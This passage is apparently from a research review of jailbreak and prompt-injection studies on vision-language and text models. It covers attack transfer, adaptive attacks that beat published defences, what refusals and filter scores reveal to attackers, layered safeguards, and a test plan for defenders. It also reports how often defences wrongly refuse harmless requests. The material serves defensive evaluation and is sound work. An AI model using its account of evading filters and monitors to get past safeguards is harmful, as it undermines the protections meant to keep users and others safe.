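where φ(x) is the model's internal representation of the input and w is the set of weights that reads it. A second model can rotate the whole representation and adjust its weights to match, so that it gives the same output for every input. Any attack on the input then works equally well on both models. An attack that adds a disturbance δ directly to the representation is different. It changes the first output by w · δ and the second by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation. If the attacker chooses the best δ for the first model and Q is random, the share of the effect that survives on the second is zero on average, with a typical size of 1/√H in H dimensions. For a representation with 4,096 dimensions, that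 is about 1.6%.

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts like a disturbance of this kind, because the projector feeds it straight into the language model's internal space. Text is the input that all the models share. To test this, they took two VLMs at a time from a group of 16, made attack text for that pair, and tried it on the other 14 without an image. The ASR on those models ranged from 0 to 100%. It tended to be higher when the language models came from the same family, while the choice of vision component hardly mattered.

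So text can transfer where images from the same suite of models did not, but with results ranging from 0 to 100%, it is far from reliable. One objection to the theory is that pixels are an input too, and two VLMs receive exactly the same picture. If both describe ordinary photographs correctly, one might expect a change to the photograph to affect both. Gupta and colleagues found that projectors encode the same picture very differently, and that the language model's later layers make these encodings similar again if the VLMs share a language model. This is a good reason to expect image transfer to be difficult, but it doesn't rule it out.

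### Images designed to transfer

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, February 2026) reported much better results. (Two of the researchers, Yige Li and Xingjun Ma, also worked on BlueSuffix.) A single image made on one open model, Qwen2-VL, raised the average ASR on five other open VLMs from 6% to 52% on AdvBench and from 35% to 59% on MM-SafetyBench. Two older attacks that rely on optimised images did no better on average than plain requests.

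The new attack also changes the wording around the request, so part of the gain could come from that. Cui and colleagues tested the parts separately on four of the five models. These are the ASRs on AdvBench, in per cent:

| Target | Plain request | New wording, no image | New wording, image not designed to transfer | New wording, image designed to transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 2 | 10 | 28 | 72 |
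| Qwen2.5-VL | 0 | 0 | 2 | 36 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21 | 91 | 80 | 93 |
| GLM-4.1V | 2 | 2 | 9 | 30 |

On LLaVA-1.6, the wording alone accounted for nearly all of the attack's success. On the other three models, the image was essential, and its design made a large difference. Broadly transferable attack images therefore exist, at least for open models of this size. The failures of 2024 had a lot to do with how people made the images. This fits the explanation about too much freedom better than a strict reading of the projector theory.

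The results on commercial models are weaker. The attack success rate rose from 26% to 39% on GPT-4.1 nano, from 28% to 42% on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 6% to 16% on Claude 3 Haiku. The percentages imply about 50 requests per model, so each rise could be due to chance, though all three together probably aren't. Cui and colleagues left the most harmful requests out of these tests. They also don't report results for the wording alone on these models, so it's unknown how much of the gain came from the image.

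They also found that attacks developed on LLaVA-1.6 transferred less well than attacks developed on other models, which they attribute to its weak safety training. LLaVA-1.6 answered 80% of the plain requests in one of their test sets. If a model usually complies without an attack, attacking it may teach little about how to overcome resistance in other models. Very weak models would then be poor choices for developing attacks that transfer. But this evidence comes from one model, which differs from the others in more than its safety training.

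### What carried over to Gemini?

Zhao and colleagues tested Defense2Attack on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model. They made the attack image on one of their three open models and sent it to Gemini with the rewritten request and the suffix. The table compares the attack success rates (ASRs), in per cent, with their earlier results from the BlueSuffix project. Each column covers attack images made on a different open model. Plain requests used an ordinary image, so their rate is the same in every column.

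| Test set | Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Plain request | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| | BAP | 40.98 | 41.07 | 40.71 |
| | Defense2Attack | 53.57 | 56.73 | 49.88 |
| RedTeam-2K | Plain request | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| | BAP | 52.95 | 51.15 | 50.05 |
| | Defense2Attack | 57.95 | 55.10 | 50.80 |
| Harmful Instructions | Plain request | 5 | 5 | 5 |
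| | VAA (image only) | 2.5 | 10 | 5 |
| | Defense2Attack | 45 | 50 | 45 |

Gemini refused plain requests far more often than the open models did, yet Defense2Attack kept about two-thirds of its success on MM-SafetyBench and about half on AdvBench, where it reached 36% to 41%. Its lead over BAP shrank on RedTeam-2K, as it did on the open models. The leads there were 5.00, 3.95 and 0.75 points, and the last could easily be due to chance.

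Most of this success seems to come from the rewritten text. VAA, an image-only attack, succeeded on one to four of the 40 Harmful Instructions. Plain requests succeeded on two, and Defense2Attack on 18 to 20. ImgJP, another image-only attack, succeeded on 8 of 100 AdvBench requests. In the ablation on MM-SafetyBench, the rewritten text alone had a success rate above 40% on Gemini, while the full attack averaged 53%. The text alone achieved about three-quarters of the full attack's gain over plain requests.

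However, the figures for images and for text come from different test sets. An image-only attack might also have scored higher on MM-SafetyBench, which includes disputed questions about politics, money and health. VAA and ImgJP also use different images from Defense2Attack. Zhao and colleagues tested their own image alone on MM-SafetyBench and call it "quite effective" compared with plain requests, but they don't report its success rate.

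Two results from the BlueSuffix project fit this explanation poorly. First, two text-only attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, succeeded on only 7% and 8% of AdvBench requests against Gemini. GCG's failure is unsurprising because it produces gibberish tuned to a particular model, but AutoDAN's text is readable, so its failure is harder to explain. Some kinds of wording evidently transfer much better than others.

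The second result is harder to explain. Cleaning the image cut BAP's success on Gemini from about 41% to between 1.4% and 2.7%, which is almost the rate for plain requests. If BAP had worked mainly through its wording, it should have kept most of its success. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Gemini's stronger safety mechanisms recognise risks more easily with a defence's help. But a cleaned image contains no warning, so this doesn't explain why the wording stopped working. BAP's text may be weaker than Defense2Attack's and need the image to succeed, or Gemini or the judging may have changed between the two projects. Testing both attacks' texts with an ordinary image on the same version of Gemini would help to decide between these explanations.

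Even if the wording accounts for most of the attack's success, we learn little about how much a weak model helps, because GPT-4o wrote the wording without an open VLM. Since s is over 40% and t averages 53%, practising on a weak model added at most 13 percentage points here. It may have added less, because some of those points come from the suffix, and Zhao and colleagues don't report which model's answers they used to train the suffix generator for the Gemini tests. If they used Gemini's own answers, the suffix isn't an example of transfer.

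### Does a slightly robust model make a better source?

The nearest precedent for a weak defence that helps attackers comes from image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "dog" or "teapot". Developers can make a classifier more robust through adversarial training, which means training it on pictures altered to fool it. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) found that a small amount of this training makes attacks developed on the classifier much more effective against other models.

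They altered 1,000 pictures so that a source classifier would put each into a particular wrong category, then counted how often other classifiers made the same mistake. The size of the alterations was the same for every source. The table gives the success rate in per cent:

| Target | Ordinary source | Slightly robust source | More robust source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
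| VGG16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| ResNet50v2 | 15.3 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

Making the source model slightly robust helped the attack against every target. More robustness helped further against ViT and CLIP, whose designs are very different from the source's, but made the attack less effective against the other three targets. Success fell further with even more robust sources. Targets that had received strong adversarial training resisted attacks from an ordinary source, but attacks from more robust sources succeeded against them much more often. For classifiers, a partly defended model can therefore help an attacker against a strongly defended one.

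Springer and colleagues explain this by the visual patterns, or features, that each classifier relies on. Some features are fragile, meaning that a tiny change to the pixels can create or destroy them. Ordinary classifiers rely on different mixtures of fragile features, so an attack on one may alter features that another ignores. A slightly robust classifier ignores the most fragile features, so an attack on it has to change features that other classifiers also use, and is more likely to work on them too. A very robust classifier ignores so many features that an attack on it may not change much of what ordinary classifiers rely on.

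To check this, they altered one picture until the source model represented it much like another picture, then measured how similar the target model's representations of the two were. On a scale where 1 means the representations point in the same direction, the average for ViT rose from 0.07 with an ordinary source to 0.21 with a moderately robust one, then fell to 0.09 with a very robust one, which matches the account.

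*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) analyses the same effect by looking at whether the same pixel changes harm both the source and target models, and how smoothly the source responds to small changes. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also reports that attacks made on adversarially trained image models transfer better to other models. It raises the possibility that strengthening one model's defence could make other models more vulnerable to attackers who have no access to those models' weights.

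Nobody seems to have tested this for jailbreaks of VLMs. The closest work concerns models that control robots from camera images and instructions. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) calls adversarial training of such a large model impractical, because it needs huge amounts of data and computing power and can make the robot worse at its tasks. The researchers instead imitated the effect of adversarial training while making their attack, so they didn't test a robust source model.

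The CLIP result gives some reason to expect an effect in VLMs, since LLaVA uses a version of CLIP as its image encoder. But the encoder's output must also pass through the projector. If Gupta and colleagues are right that projectors prevent most transfer, an attack that affects many encoders in the same way may still fail on most VLMs. A first test that needs little compute would be to give only the encoder some adversarial training, then compare attack images made against the model with and without that training.

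Safety training is also a different kind of defence, since it teaches a model to refuse requests, not to withstand altered pixels. Schaeffer and colleagues found that safety training in the source model made no difference, but almost none of their images transferred, so a difference would have been hard to detect. LLaVA-1.6 did poorly as a source, which suggests that some safety training might help attacks transfer. Testing this would require making attacks on several versions of the same VLM with different amounts of safety training, then trying them all on one separate target.

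### Newer models

None of these transfer studies tested a VLM released in 2026. The three open models in the Defense2Attack experiments date from 2023, and the newest models that Cui and colleagues attacked date from 2025.

Larger models may be harder to jailbreak. When Cui and colleagues attacked three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, their images worked less well on the larger ones. But images made on a larger source model transferred better, so attackers may benefit as larger open models become available.

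Changes in design could matter more. Some VLMs process images and text together from the start instead of attaching an image encoder to a finished language model. Gupta and colleagues didn't test such models, but they cite another group that tried and failed to transfer attack images between them. Gupta and colleagues also discuss the hypothesis that models' internal representations become more alike as models grow. If this is true of image representations, attack images might transfer more easily between future VLMs than they did in 2024.

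Jailbreak wording doesn't depend on models having matching encoders or projectors, so those changes give less reason to expect protection from it. Plain requests succeeded 1% to 5% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Flash in Zhao and colleagues' tests, depending on the test set, and 28% of the time on the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in Cui and colleagues' tests. The requests and judges differed, so this doesn't show that the newer model is weaker, but one can't assume that newer models are always harder to jailbreak either. The developer of a current VLM could test Defense2Attack's wording on it directly, using ordinary images and without attacking any other model.

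## What does an attacker gain from knowing the defence?

An attacker who knows how a defence works, or can see how it responds, usually gets past it sooner. In the best tests so far, adaptive attackers beat most weak defences, but they seldom did better than they did against the same model with no defence.

An attacker can learn about a defence by studying its design or by probing the system. The design may be described in papers, source code or product documentation, which the attacker can read before sending any requests. Probing produces signals such as refusals, confidence scores and messages that show which filter acted. A developer can reduce these signals at any time, for instance by hiding the scores, but can't take back a published design.

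### How much do signals help?

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) measured how the number of queries an attacker needs depends on what each reply reveals. It tested seven text models with three kinds of attack, including jailbreaks. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the model's scores for each token needed about a hundred, and those who saw its written reasoning needed a few dozen.

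The extra information helped only attacks that adjusted to each reply. Doubling it roughly halved the number of queries these attacks needed, but there was no such relationship for attacks that kept paraphrasing the same request.

Kaneko and Baldwin also offer a formula. Let T be whether an attack succeeds, Z what the attacker sees, and I(Z; T) the information that one reply gives about T, in bits. To bring the chance of error down to ε, they claim, an attacker needs at least

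N = log₂(1/ε) / I(Z; T)

queries. For a 1% error, this gives 66 queries at 0.1 bits per reply and 13 at 0.5 bits.

This can't be a strict minimum. If T is equally likely to be yes or no and a single reply reveals it with certainty, then I(Z; T) is 1 bit and one query is enough, but the formula gives seven. Predicting whether an attack will work is also a different task from finding one that does. The formula is better treated as a rule of thumb, and the measured query counts don't depend on it.

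Those counts are for signals from the model itself, not from a defence. For a defence, a simple limit is more useful. If it refuses a share r of the attacker's attempts, then learning whether an attempt got through gives at most

−r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)

bits. This is 1 bit when the defence refuses half of all attempts, and only 0.08 bits when it refuses 99%. A score with ten equally likely levels could give 3.3 bits. So a weak defence can indeed tell an attacker more per attempt than a strong one. But an attacker who gets through half the time hardly needs the information.

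Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), a different group from the BlueSuffix team, argue in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* that refusals in particular help attackers. Many automated attacks revise a request after each refusal and stop when they seem to have succeeded. The group's defence, ProAct, replaces refusals with harmless answers that look like successful jailbreaks, so that the attacking program stops early. ProAct cut the ASR by 11 to 61 percentage points on average, depending on the model, and by up to 94 points.

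The results are impressive, but they don't show how much attackers learn from refusals. A fake success both withholds the refusal and makes the attack program stop, and the stopping could account for most of the drop. Testing a reply that neither refuses nor suggests success would separate the two effects. The four attacks also ran at their original settings, whereas an attacker who knew about ProAct would presumably check an answer before stopping.

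ProAct could also be unpleasant for ordinary users. If the model wrongly refused a harmless request, the user would get a strange answer that looks harmful, with no sign that anything had gone wrong. ProAct had no effect on results in a standard test of instruction-following, but models rarely refuse the requests in such a test, so it reveals little about this problem.

### Twelve defences, tested again

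In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. The attackers got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the papers proposing those defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

They tested ten of the defences against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. For the two jailbreak defences, the ASR reached 98% against RPO, an optimised safety prompt, and 100% against Circuit Breakers, a form of safety training. StruQ failed in every case they tried. The ASR against Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The attacker could switch a model protected by Data Sentinel to a different task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence, although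 Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

For the other seven, Nasr and colleagues used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model carries out office tasks and the attacker hides instructions in the material it reads. The table compares a fixed attack from the benchmark with an automated search that adapts to the defence. Query counts are the median before the first success, leaving out scenarios where the search failed.

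| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive (%) | Queries | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 13 | 75 | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 14 | 47 | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 14 | 69 | 38 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 30 | 81 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 46 | 49 | 82 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 21 | 75 | 45 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 22 | 56 | 76 |
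| MELON | 0 | 89 | 20 | 71 | 110 |

Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. The next four are filters. MELON runs the model a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions, since those actions probably came from the untrusted material, not the user.

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. Testing any defence on that model with that attack would therefore have given an ASR of 0%, whether or not the defence worked.

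The MELON results also measure directly how much knowing the design helps an attacker. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded in every scenario with no defence, in 76% with MELON when the attacker knew nothing about it, and in 95% when the attacker knew the full design. That knowledge therefore cut MELON's protection from 24 percentage points to 5. With 80 scenarios, the 19-point difference is too large to be due to chance.

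Human testers did better still. More than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and at least one of them succeeded in every scenario. The automated search attempted 29 of those scenarios and succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each scenario and the search had one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

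### Weak defences or weak tests?

A reader could easily take these results to mean that weak defences help attackers. The ASR against Spotlighting on Gemini rises from 28% to 99%, after all. But those two figures have the same defence and different attackers, so the 71-point gap shows how much better the second attacker is. To find the effect of the defence, we have to keep the attacker fixed:

effect of the defence = ASR(adaptive, defended) − ASR(adaptive, undefended).

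For Spotlighting on Gemini, this is 99 − 100, or −1 point. The defence did almost nothing in either direction.

A defence can look strong against a fixed set of attacks because the set covers only a small, familiar part of what an attacker might try. If the defence blocks every attack in the set and nothing else, its measured ASR is zero, but the model is as vulnerable to other attacks as it was without the defence.

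Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training, so it can be compared with the original. The training cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the adaptive search's only from 100% to 96%. It also raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37. The training helped, but far less than the fixed attack's results suggested.

The seven added defences and four models give 28 such comparisons. The adaptive ASR is lower with the defence in 23, the same in two and higher in three. Two of the rises are from 96% to 99%, a difference of two scenarios out of 80. In the third, the ASR on GPT-5 Mini rises from 75% to 81% with Protect AI, but the researchers left out some tasks that the filter made impossible, so the two rates don't cover the same tasks. The attacker also needed more queries in 22 of the 28.

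*The Attacker Moves Second* is therefore evidence that earlier tests were weak, and fairly good evidence that weak defences don't usually help attackers. When the defence was a filter, the search received the filter's confidence score and whether it had flagged an attempt. This information may well have helped, but with one doubtful exception it didn't help enough to offset the filter's protection. Nasr and colleagues didn't run the same search with the scores hidden, so the value of the scores alone is unknown.

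The competition results seem to suggest the opposite. Entrants faced the same task with and without a defence, and in 17 of 30 comparisons a larger share of their submissions succeeded with the defence on. For PromptGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The share fell in ten other comparisons, including from 11.1% to 0.4% for MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning.

These are shares of submissions, though, so they depend heavily on who entered and how often. The shortest successful texts won prizes, which gave people who had found a working text a reason to keep submitting shorter versions. One skilled and persistent entrant could greatly raise the rate for a challenge. People may also have reused what they learned on the undefended version. A fair test would have randomly assigned entrants to one version or the other and counted how many succeeded within a set number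 of attempts.

All of this evidence is about text, and mostly about prompt injection. Attacks can also succeed against VLMs with several safeguards. *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an ASR of 52.8% on commercial models. But nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with and without each defence for VLM jailbreaks under an adaptive attacker.

### BlueSuffix's own adaptive test

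The closest evidence is a small test in the BlueSuffix paper. Zhao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew every part of their defence, including the trained suffix generator. They took the image and text that BlueSuffix had cleaned, ran BAP on them again, and passed the result back through BlueSuffix before giving it to LLaVA.

The average ASR over the 13 topics of MM-SafetyBench rose from 4.65% to 5.64%. The percentages imply 90 successes out of 1,680 instead of 75, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate went up on seven topics, down on three and stayed the same on three. The largest rise was on legal advice, from 4 to 10 successes out of 130 questions. On physical harm, a more worrying topic, successes rose from 7 to 12 out of 144.

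Zhao and colleagues conclude that BlueSuffix is "highly robust to this adaptive attack", but robustness to this attack doesn't establish that the defence is robust in general. The test used BAP, an existing method, without changing it to suit BlueSuffix. The attacker supposedly knew the whole design but used that knowledge only to choose a different starting point. A truly adaptive attacker would look for inputs that still work after cleaning, and would judge each attempt by how the complete defended system responded.

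BlueSuffix's text purifier is meant to make the risks in a request stand out, so an attacker who starts from the purified text may be worse off than one who starts from the original request. If so, we should expect a small rise whether the defence is strong or weak.

The test also covered only one model and one run of one attack. Elsewhere in the paper, Zhao and colleagues assume that attackers prepare their prompts "secretly and independently" before submitting them, which leaves out anyone who tries again after seeing the result. They do accept that more advanced attacks might get past BlueSuffix.

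None of this shows that BlueSuffix is weak, but nobody has yet reported trying as hard to break it as others tried to break the 12 defences. The original papers behind those defences mostly reported low attack success rates too, and the rates rose only when someone tried hard to break them.

### A test plan for defenders

A developer could take the following steps to check whether a defence works and whether it makes anything worse. Each step prevents a particular mistake.

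1. Send the same requests with the defence on and off, using the same attacks, judge and number of attempts. Otherwise a stronger attacker looks like a weaker defence, as happened in the 2026 audit of input-side defences.

2. Count the changes in both directions, request by request. A fall in the overall ASR can hide jailbreaks that work only with the defence on.

3. Include requests with defence-like wording, such as warnings and talk of responsible use. Without them, a developer could miss exactly the weakness that Defense2Attack may exploit.

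4. Include neutral rewrites of the same requests as a control. Without them, the developer would blame the safety talk for what any good rewrite can do.

5. Report the ASR at several numbers of attempts, perhaps 1, 10, 100 and 500. A defence that only slows attackers down looks excellent in a short test. Half of the search's successes against PIGuard on Gemini took 46 queries or more, so a test that stopped there would have found an ASR of about 36% instead of 71%.

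6. Give the design to people who are trying to break it, along with automated tools and plenty of time. This guards against a defence that blocks only the attacks its developers had in mind. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers attack their own defence first, since they often know best where it is weak. They also checked successful attacks by hand, because an automated attacker can learn to fool the judge instead of the model.

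7. Report results across several versions of each attack. A defence may stop the best-known version and fail against another.

For the last step, Maple and colleagues suggest reporting three figures: the best version's success rate, the average across versions, and the share of requests on which at least one version succeeded. These can differ widely. They ran 36 versions of one attack on Mistral-7B, each with different settings. The best version had a success rate of 81%, the average was 16%, and at least one version succeeded on each of the 100 requests. On Llama 3.1, a better protected model, the corresponding figures were 17%, 3% and 43%.

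The combined figure comes from 36 settings and therefore 36 attempts, so some of the extra successes would have come from repeating a single setting 36 times. In the same group's PAIR experiments on Mistral-7B, an attacker with three rounds covered 69% of requests by using the best set of instructions each time, but only 48% by using each of the three sets once. A report should therefore give the total number of attempts next to the combined figure.

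Steps 1, 3 and 4 together can show whether a defence is especially vulnerable to safety talk. The quantity to calculate is

[ASR(defensive, on) − ASR(neutral, on)] − [ASR(defensive, off) − ASR(neutral, off)],

where "defensive" and "neutral" are the two kinds of rewrite, and "on" and "off" refer to the defence. Suppose both kinds succeed 60% of the time with the defence off. With it on, neutral rewrites succeed 20% of the time and defensive ones 45%. The result is 25 points, so the defence has a specific weakness that the developer should fix. But it still lowered the ASR for both kinds, and removing it would make things worse.

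Most of the plan is cheap, because the first five steps need only a few hundred requests, a model to rewrite them and some patience. Skilled testers are expensive, but they are the part of the plan most likely to find a serious problem. If they fail, that doesn't prove the defence is safe, only that these people didn't find a way through in the time they had.

### Should developers keep their defences secret?

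Developers have some reason to keep a defence's design secret. MELON's protection was 19 points better against an attacker who didn't know the design, which is a substantial benefit for as long as it stays secret.

Secrecy about a defence may not last long. Employees leave, documents leak, and attackers can work out a lot from how a system behaves. Nobody told the competition entrants which defences they faced, or whether they faced any, and they still found successful attacks in every challenge. Since the nineteenth century, security engineers have assumed that the enemy knows the system, a principle usually credited to Auguste Kerckhoffs. Secrecy also keeps out researchers who would report a weakness instead of exploiting it, so developers who have tested a secret defence only in-house may trust it far more than they should.

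The case for limiting signals is stronger, because a signal helps the attacker with every attempt and many signals are little use to anyone else. An ordinary user does not need to know that a filter scored a request 0.83, or which of four filters blocked it. Users do need to know that the system has refused, and roughly why, so they can rephrase a harmless request or complain about a mistake. Telling them this will help attackers a little, but the benefit to users seems to justify it.

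A sensible policy would be to publish how the defence works and how it did in tests, give users a short reason for each refusal, and share scores and filter names only with authorised testers. Query limits would also help, but they need to be low or well targeted. The median attack in the AgentDojo tests needed between 13 and 110 queries, so a limit of a thousand a day would have stopped very few attacks. Detecting users who keep sending variations of a refused request is more promising.

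Hiding a defence's signals doesn't work if attackers can run the defence themselves. Anyone who downloads an open filter can read its scores and practise attacks against it for as long as they like. A developer who uses a public filter should assume that attackers have all its signals, and test it on that basis.

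## Is a weak defence better than none, and do several add up?

A weak defence is usually better than none, as long as it refuses few harmless requests and the developer doesn't rely on it. A second or third defence can help further, but often much less than multiplying the defences' separate effects would suggest.

### What a weak defence can stop

Many people who try to jailbreak a model presumably copy a prompt that someone else has published. A defence that blocks known attacks will stop them, even if an expert can get past it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, compared a copied attack with an automated search that knew which defence it faced. These are some of their results on Vicuna, a text model, in per cent:

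| Defence | ASR, copied attack | ASR, attack tuned to the defence | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 74 | 8 |
| Perplexity filter | 0 | 72 | 8 |
| Safety prompt | 13 | 75 | 39 |
| SmoothLLM | 5 | 65 | 20 |
| Guard model | 0 | 3 | 26 |

(The guard model is a separate language model that filters both requests and answers.)

The perplexity filter is useless against the tuned attack, but it stops the copied one completely and refuses no extra harmless requests. A developer who removed it because experts can beat it would lose that protection and gain almost nothing. The case for the safety prompt is less clear, because it stops more than half of the copied attacks that would have worked but makes the model refuse 31 more harmless requests in every 100. The harmless requests in that test were counterparts of the harmful ones, so ordinary users would probably see fewer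 extra refusals.

*AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that inserts punctuation into requests to disrupt jailbreaks. Across 33 text models, it cut the share of highly harmful answers from 49.8% to 26.9%, while the average score for answers to ordinary questions fell only from 8.62 to 8.35 out of 10. The attackers didn't know about the defence, and Reš and colleagues don't claim that it protects against attackers who do.

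A weak defence can also slow down the attackers it doesn't stop. If it blocks a share b of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, and attempts are independent, the average number of attempts rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − b).

A defence that blocks half of all jailbreak attempts doubles the attacker's work. This may be enough to make a casual attacker give up, and it gives the provider more chances to notice a persistent one.

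### What it can cost

Refusing harmless requests is the most obvious drawback, because harmless requests are common. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, a filter that wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests will refuse about ten of them for every attack it has a chance to stop.

Developers can also misjudge how much a defence will interfere with ordinary use. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one of their filters to block about 1% of general instructions, but it blocked 26% of the harmless requests in their main test. The effect also depends on how the defence is implemented. When Reš and colleagues put Llama Guard in front of their models, the average score for answers to ordinary questions fell from 8.62 to 1.10, although they warn that their set-up may be to blame. Luo and Han used a later version of Llama Guard to check answers, and answer quality fell by only 4%.

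False confidence may do more damage. The guard model let through 3% of attacks from the tuned search. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried an attack in which a language model rewrites the request. It succeeded 19% of the time, even though it examined about a thirtieth as many candidates. A developer who had run only the first test would have underestimated the risk by a factor of about six.

This matters if the developer acts on the wrong number. Total harm depends on the ASR multiplied by the number of attacks and the damage each success can do. If a defence halves the ASR but leads the developer to release a model that can do three times as much damage per success, total harm rises. Developers can avoid this by testing the defence properly and allowing for its possible failure when they decide whether to release the model.

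Some defences also backfire on particular models, though usually only slightly, and developers can test for this before they deploy anything.

### Would removing the defence help?

Even if Zhao and colleagues are right that defensive wording makes jailbreaks stronger, that wouldn't be a reason to remove defences. The attacker writes the wording, and can do so whether or not the target has a safety prompt or a filter. Zhao and colleagues' attack succeeded on about four-fifths of MM-SafetyBench requests against open models with no added defence.

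To see what would justify removal, write N for the success rate of an attack with neutral wording and D for the rate with defensive wording. An attacker who can try both will use whichever works better. Removing the defence then makes the model safer only if

max(N, D) with the defence > max(N, D) without it.

The central claim, that D is greater than N, is a different comparison. A defence may still lower the attacker's best success rate even if its wording helps the attacker. If it raised that rate, the developer should remove or redesign it. Nobody has reported such a result for this attack.

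### When do layers multiply?

Two defences that each let through half of all attacks will together let through a quarter if their failures are independent, meaning that getting past one makes an attack neither more nor less likely to get past the other. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, the second adds no protection and half of all attacks still get through.

For two defences that see the same input and let through shares p₁ and p₂, the share that gets past both is

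p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each lets through 20%, both together let through 4% when ρ = 0, 12% when ρ = 0.5 and 20% when ρ = 1.

The BlueSuffix experiments include a test of this on VLMs. Zhao and colleagues tried image cleaning and a safety prompt against BAP, first separately and then together. Some BAP attacks fail even without a defence, so the calculation should start from the undefended rate. On LLaVA, image cleaning leaves 32.47/61.02, or 53%, of the successful attacks, and the safety prompt leaves 28.36/61.02, or 46%. Independence therefore predicts

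61.02 × (32.47/61.02) × (28.36/61.02) ≈ 15.1%.

The same calculation for the other open models gives these ASRs, in per cent:

| Defence | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.02 | 62.26 | 58.48 |
| Image cleaning | 32.47 | 22.83 | 25.25 |
| Safety prompt | 28.36 | 21.42 | 22.68 |
| Both, predicted | 15.1 | 7.9 | 9.8 |
| Both, observed | 11.84 | 16.07 | 19.29 |

On LLaVA, the two defences together stopped somewhat more attacks than they would have if their failures were independent. Attacks that got past one defence were more likely than average to fail against the other. This could happen if some BAP attacks depend mainly on the image and others mainly on the text.

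On MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, about twice as many attacks got through as predicted if the defences failed independently, so the defences tended to fail on the same requests. On InstructBLIP, image cleaning stopped 57% of the successful attacks when used alone, but only 15% of those that still succeeded with a safety prompt in place.

One likely reason is that some requests succeed without an attack. Both models answered about 12% of plain requests, and cleaning an image can't stop a request that works without it. But LLaVA answered 21% of plain requests and still ended up at 12% with both defences, so its safety prompt must have stopped many of those requests too.

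How well the two defences combine depends as much on the kind of attack as on the model. Against the image-only attack ImgJP, the expected rates on the three models would be 20%, 15% and 19% if the defences acted independently, and the observed rates were 19%, 16% and 17%. Against the text-only attack GCG, the two defences together worked no better than the safety prompt alone. On Gemini, either defence alone stopped nearly all BAP attacks, and using both was no better.

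The second layer at least had little effect on harmless requests. LLaVA properly answered 74.8% of them with the safety prompt and 74.0% with image cleaning added, a difference of four requests in 500. On the open models, adding image cleaning also reduced BAP's success by a useful amount.

### Seven layers against an attacker who knows them

Nobody tuned the attacks in those experiments to the combined defences. Alotaibi and Ahmed's study did this, though only for text models. They put seven defences around Vicuna and ran each attack three times on 100 harmful requests. They measured shared failures in three ways:

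- They attacked each defence separately and checked whether the same harmful requests succeeded against different defences.
- They collected the attack prompts from all these searches and sent the same prompts to every defence.
- They attacked the whole stack at once.

In the separate attacks, the six defences other than the guard model tended to fail on the same requests, mostly because some requests are much easier than others to get answered. The correlation between each pair of defences was between 0.49 and 0.65, but two runs of the same attack on Vicuna with no defence also had a correlation of 0.62. Allowing for how easy each request was removed 71% of the average correlation between defences.

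In the test with shared prompts, the guard model blocked 786 of 800 attack prompts. Four other defences blocked 0, 0, 7 and 30, and left Vicuna's answers to the rest unchanged. Combining these four would probably give little protection against this attacker, however much their designs differ.

Attacking the whole stack confirmed this. The table gives results for Vicuna in per cent:

| Defences in place | ASR | Harmless requests refused |
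|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 8 |
| Guard model alone | 3 | 26 |
| The other six together | 57 | 82 |
| All seven | 2 | 83 |

Adding six defences to the guard model cut the ASR by about one point, which could be due to chance, and made the model refuse most of the harmless requests. On another set of 400 harmless requests, chosen because models tend to wrongly refuse them, the full stack refused 398. With Llama 2 in place of Vicuna, the full stack stopped every attack and refused every harmless request in both sets.

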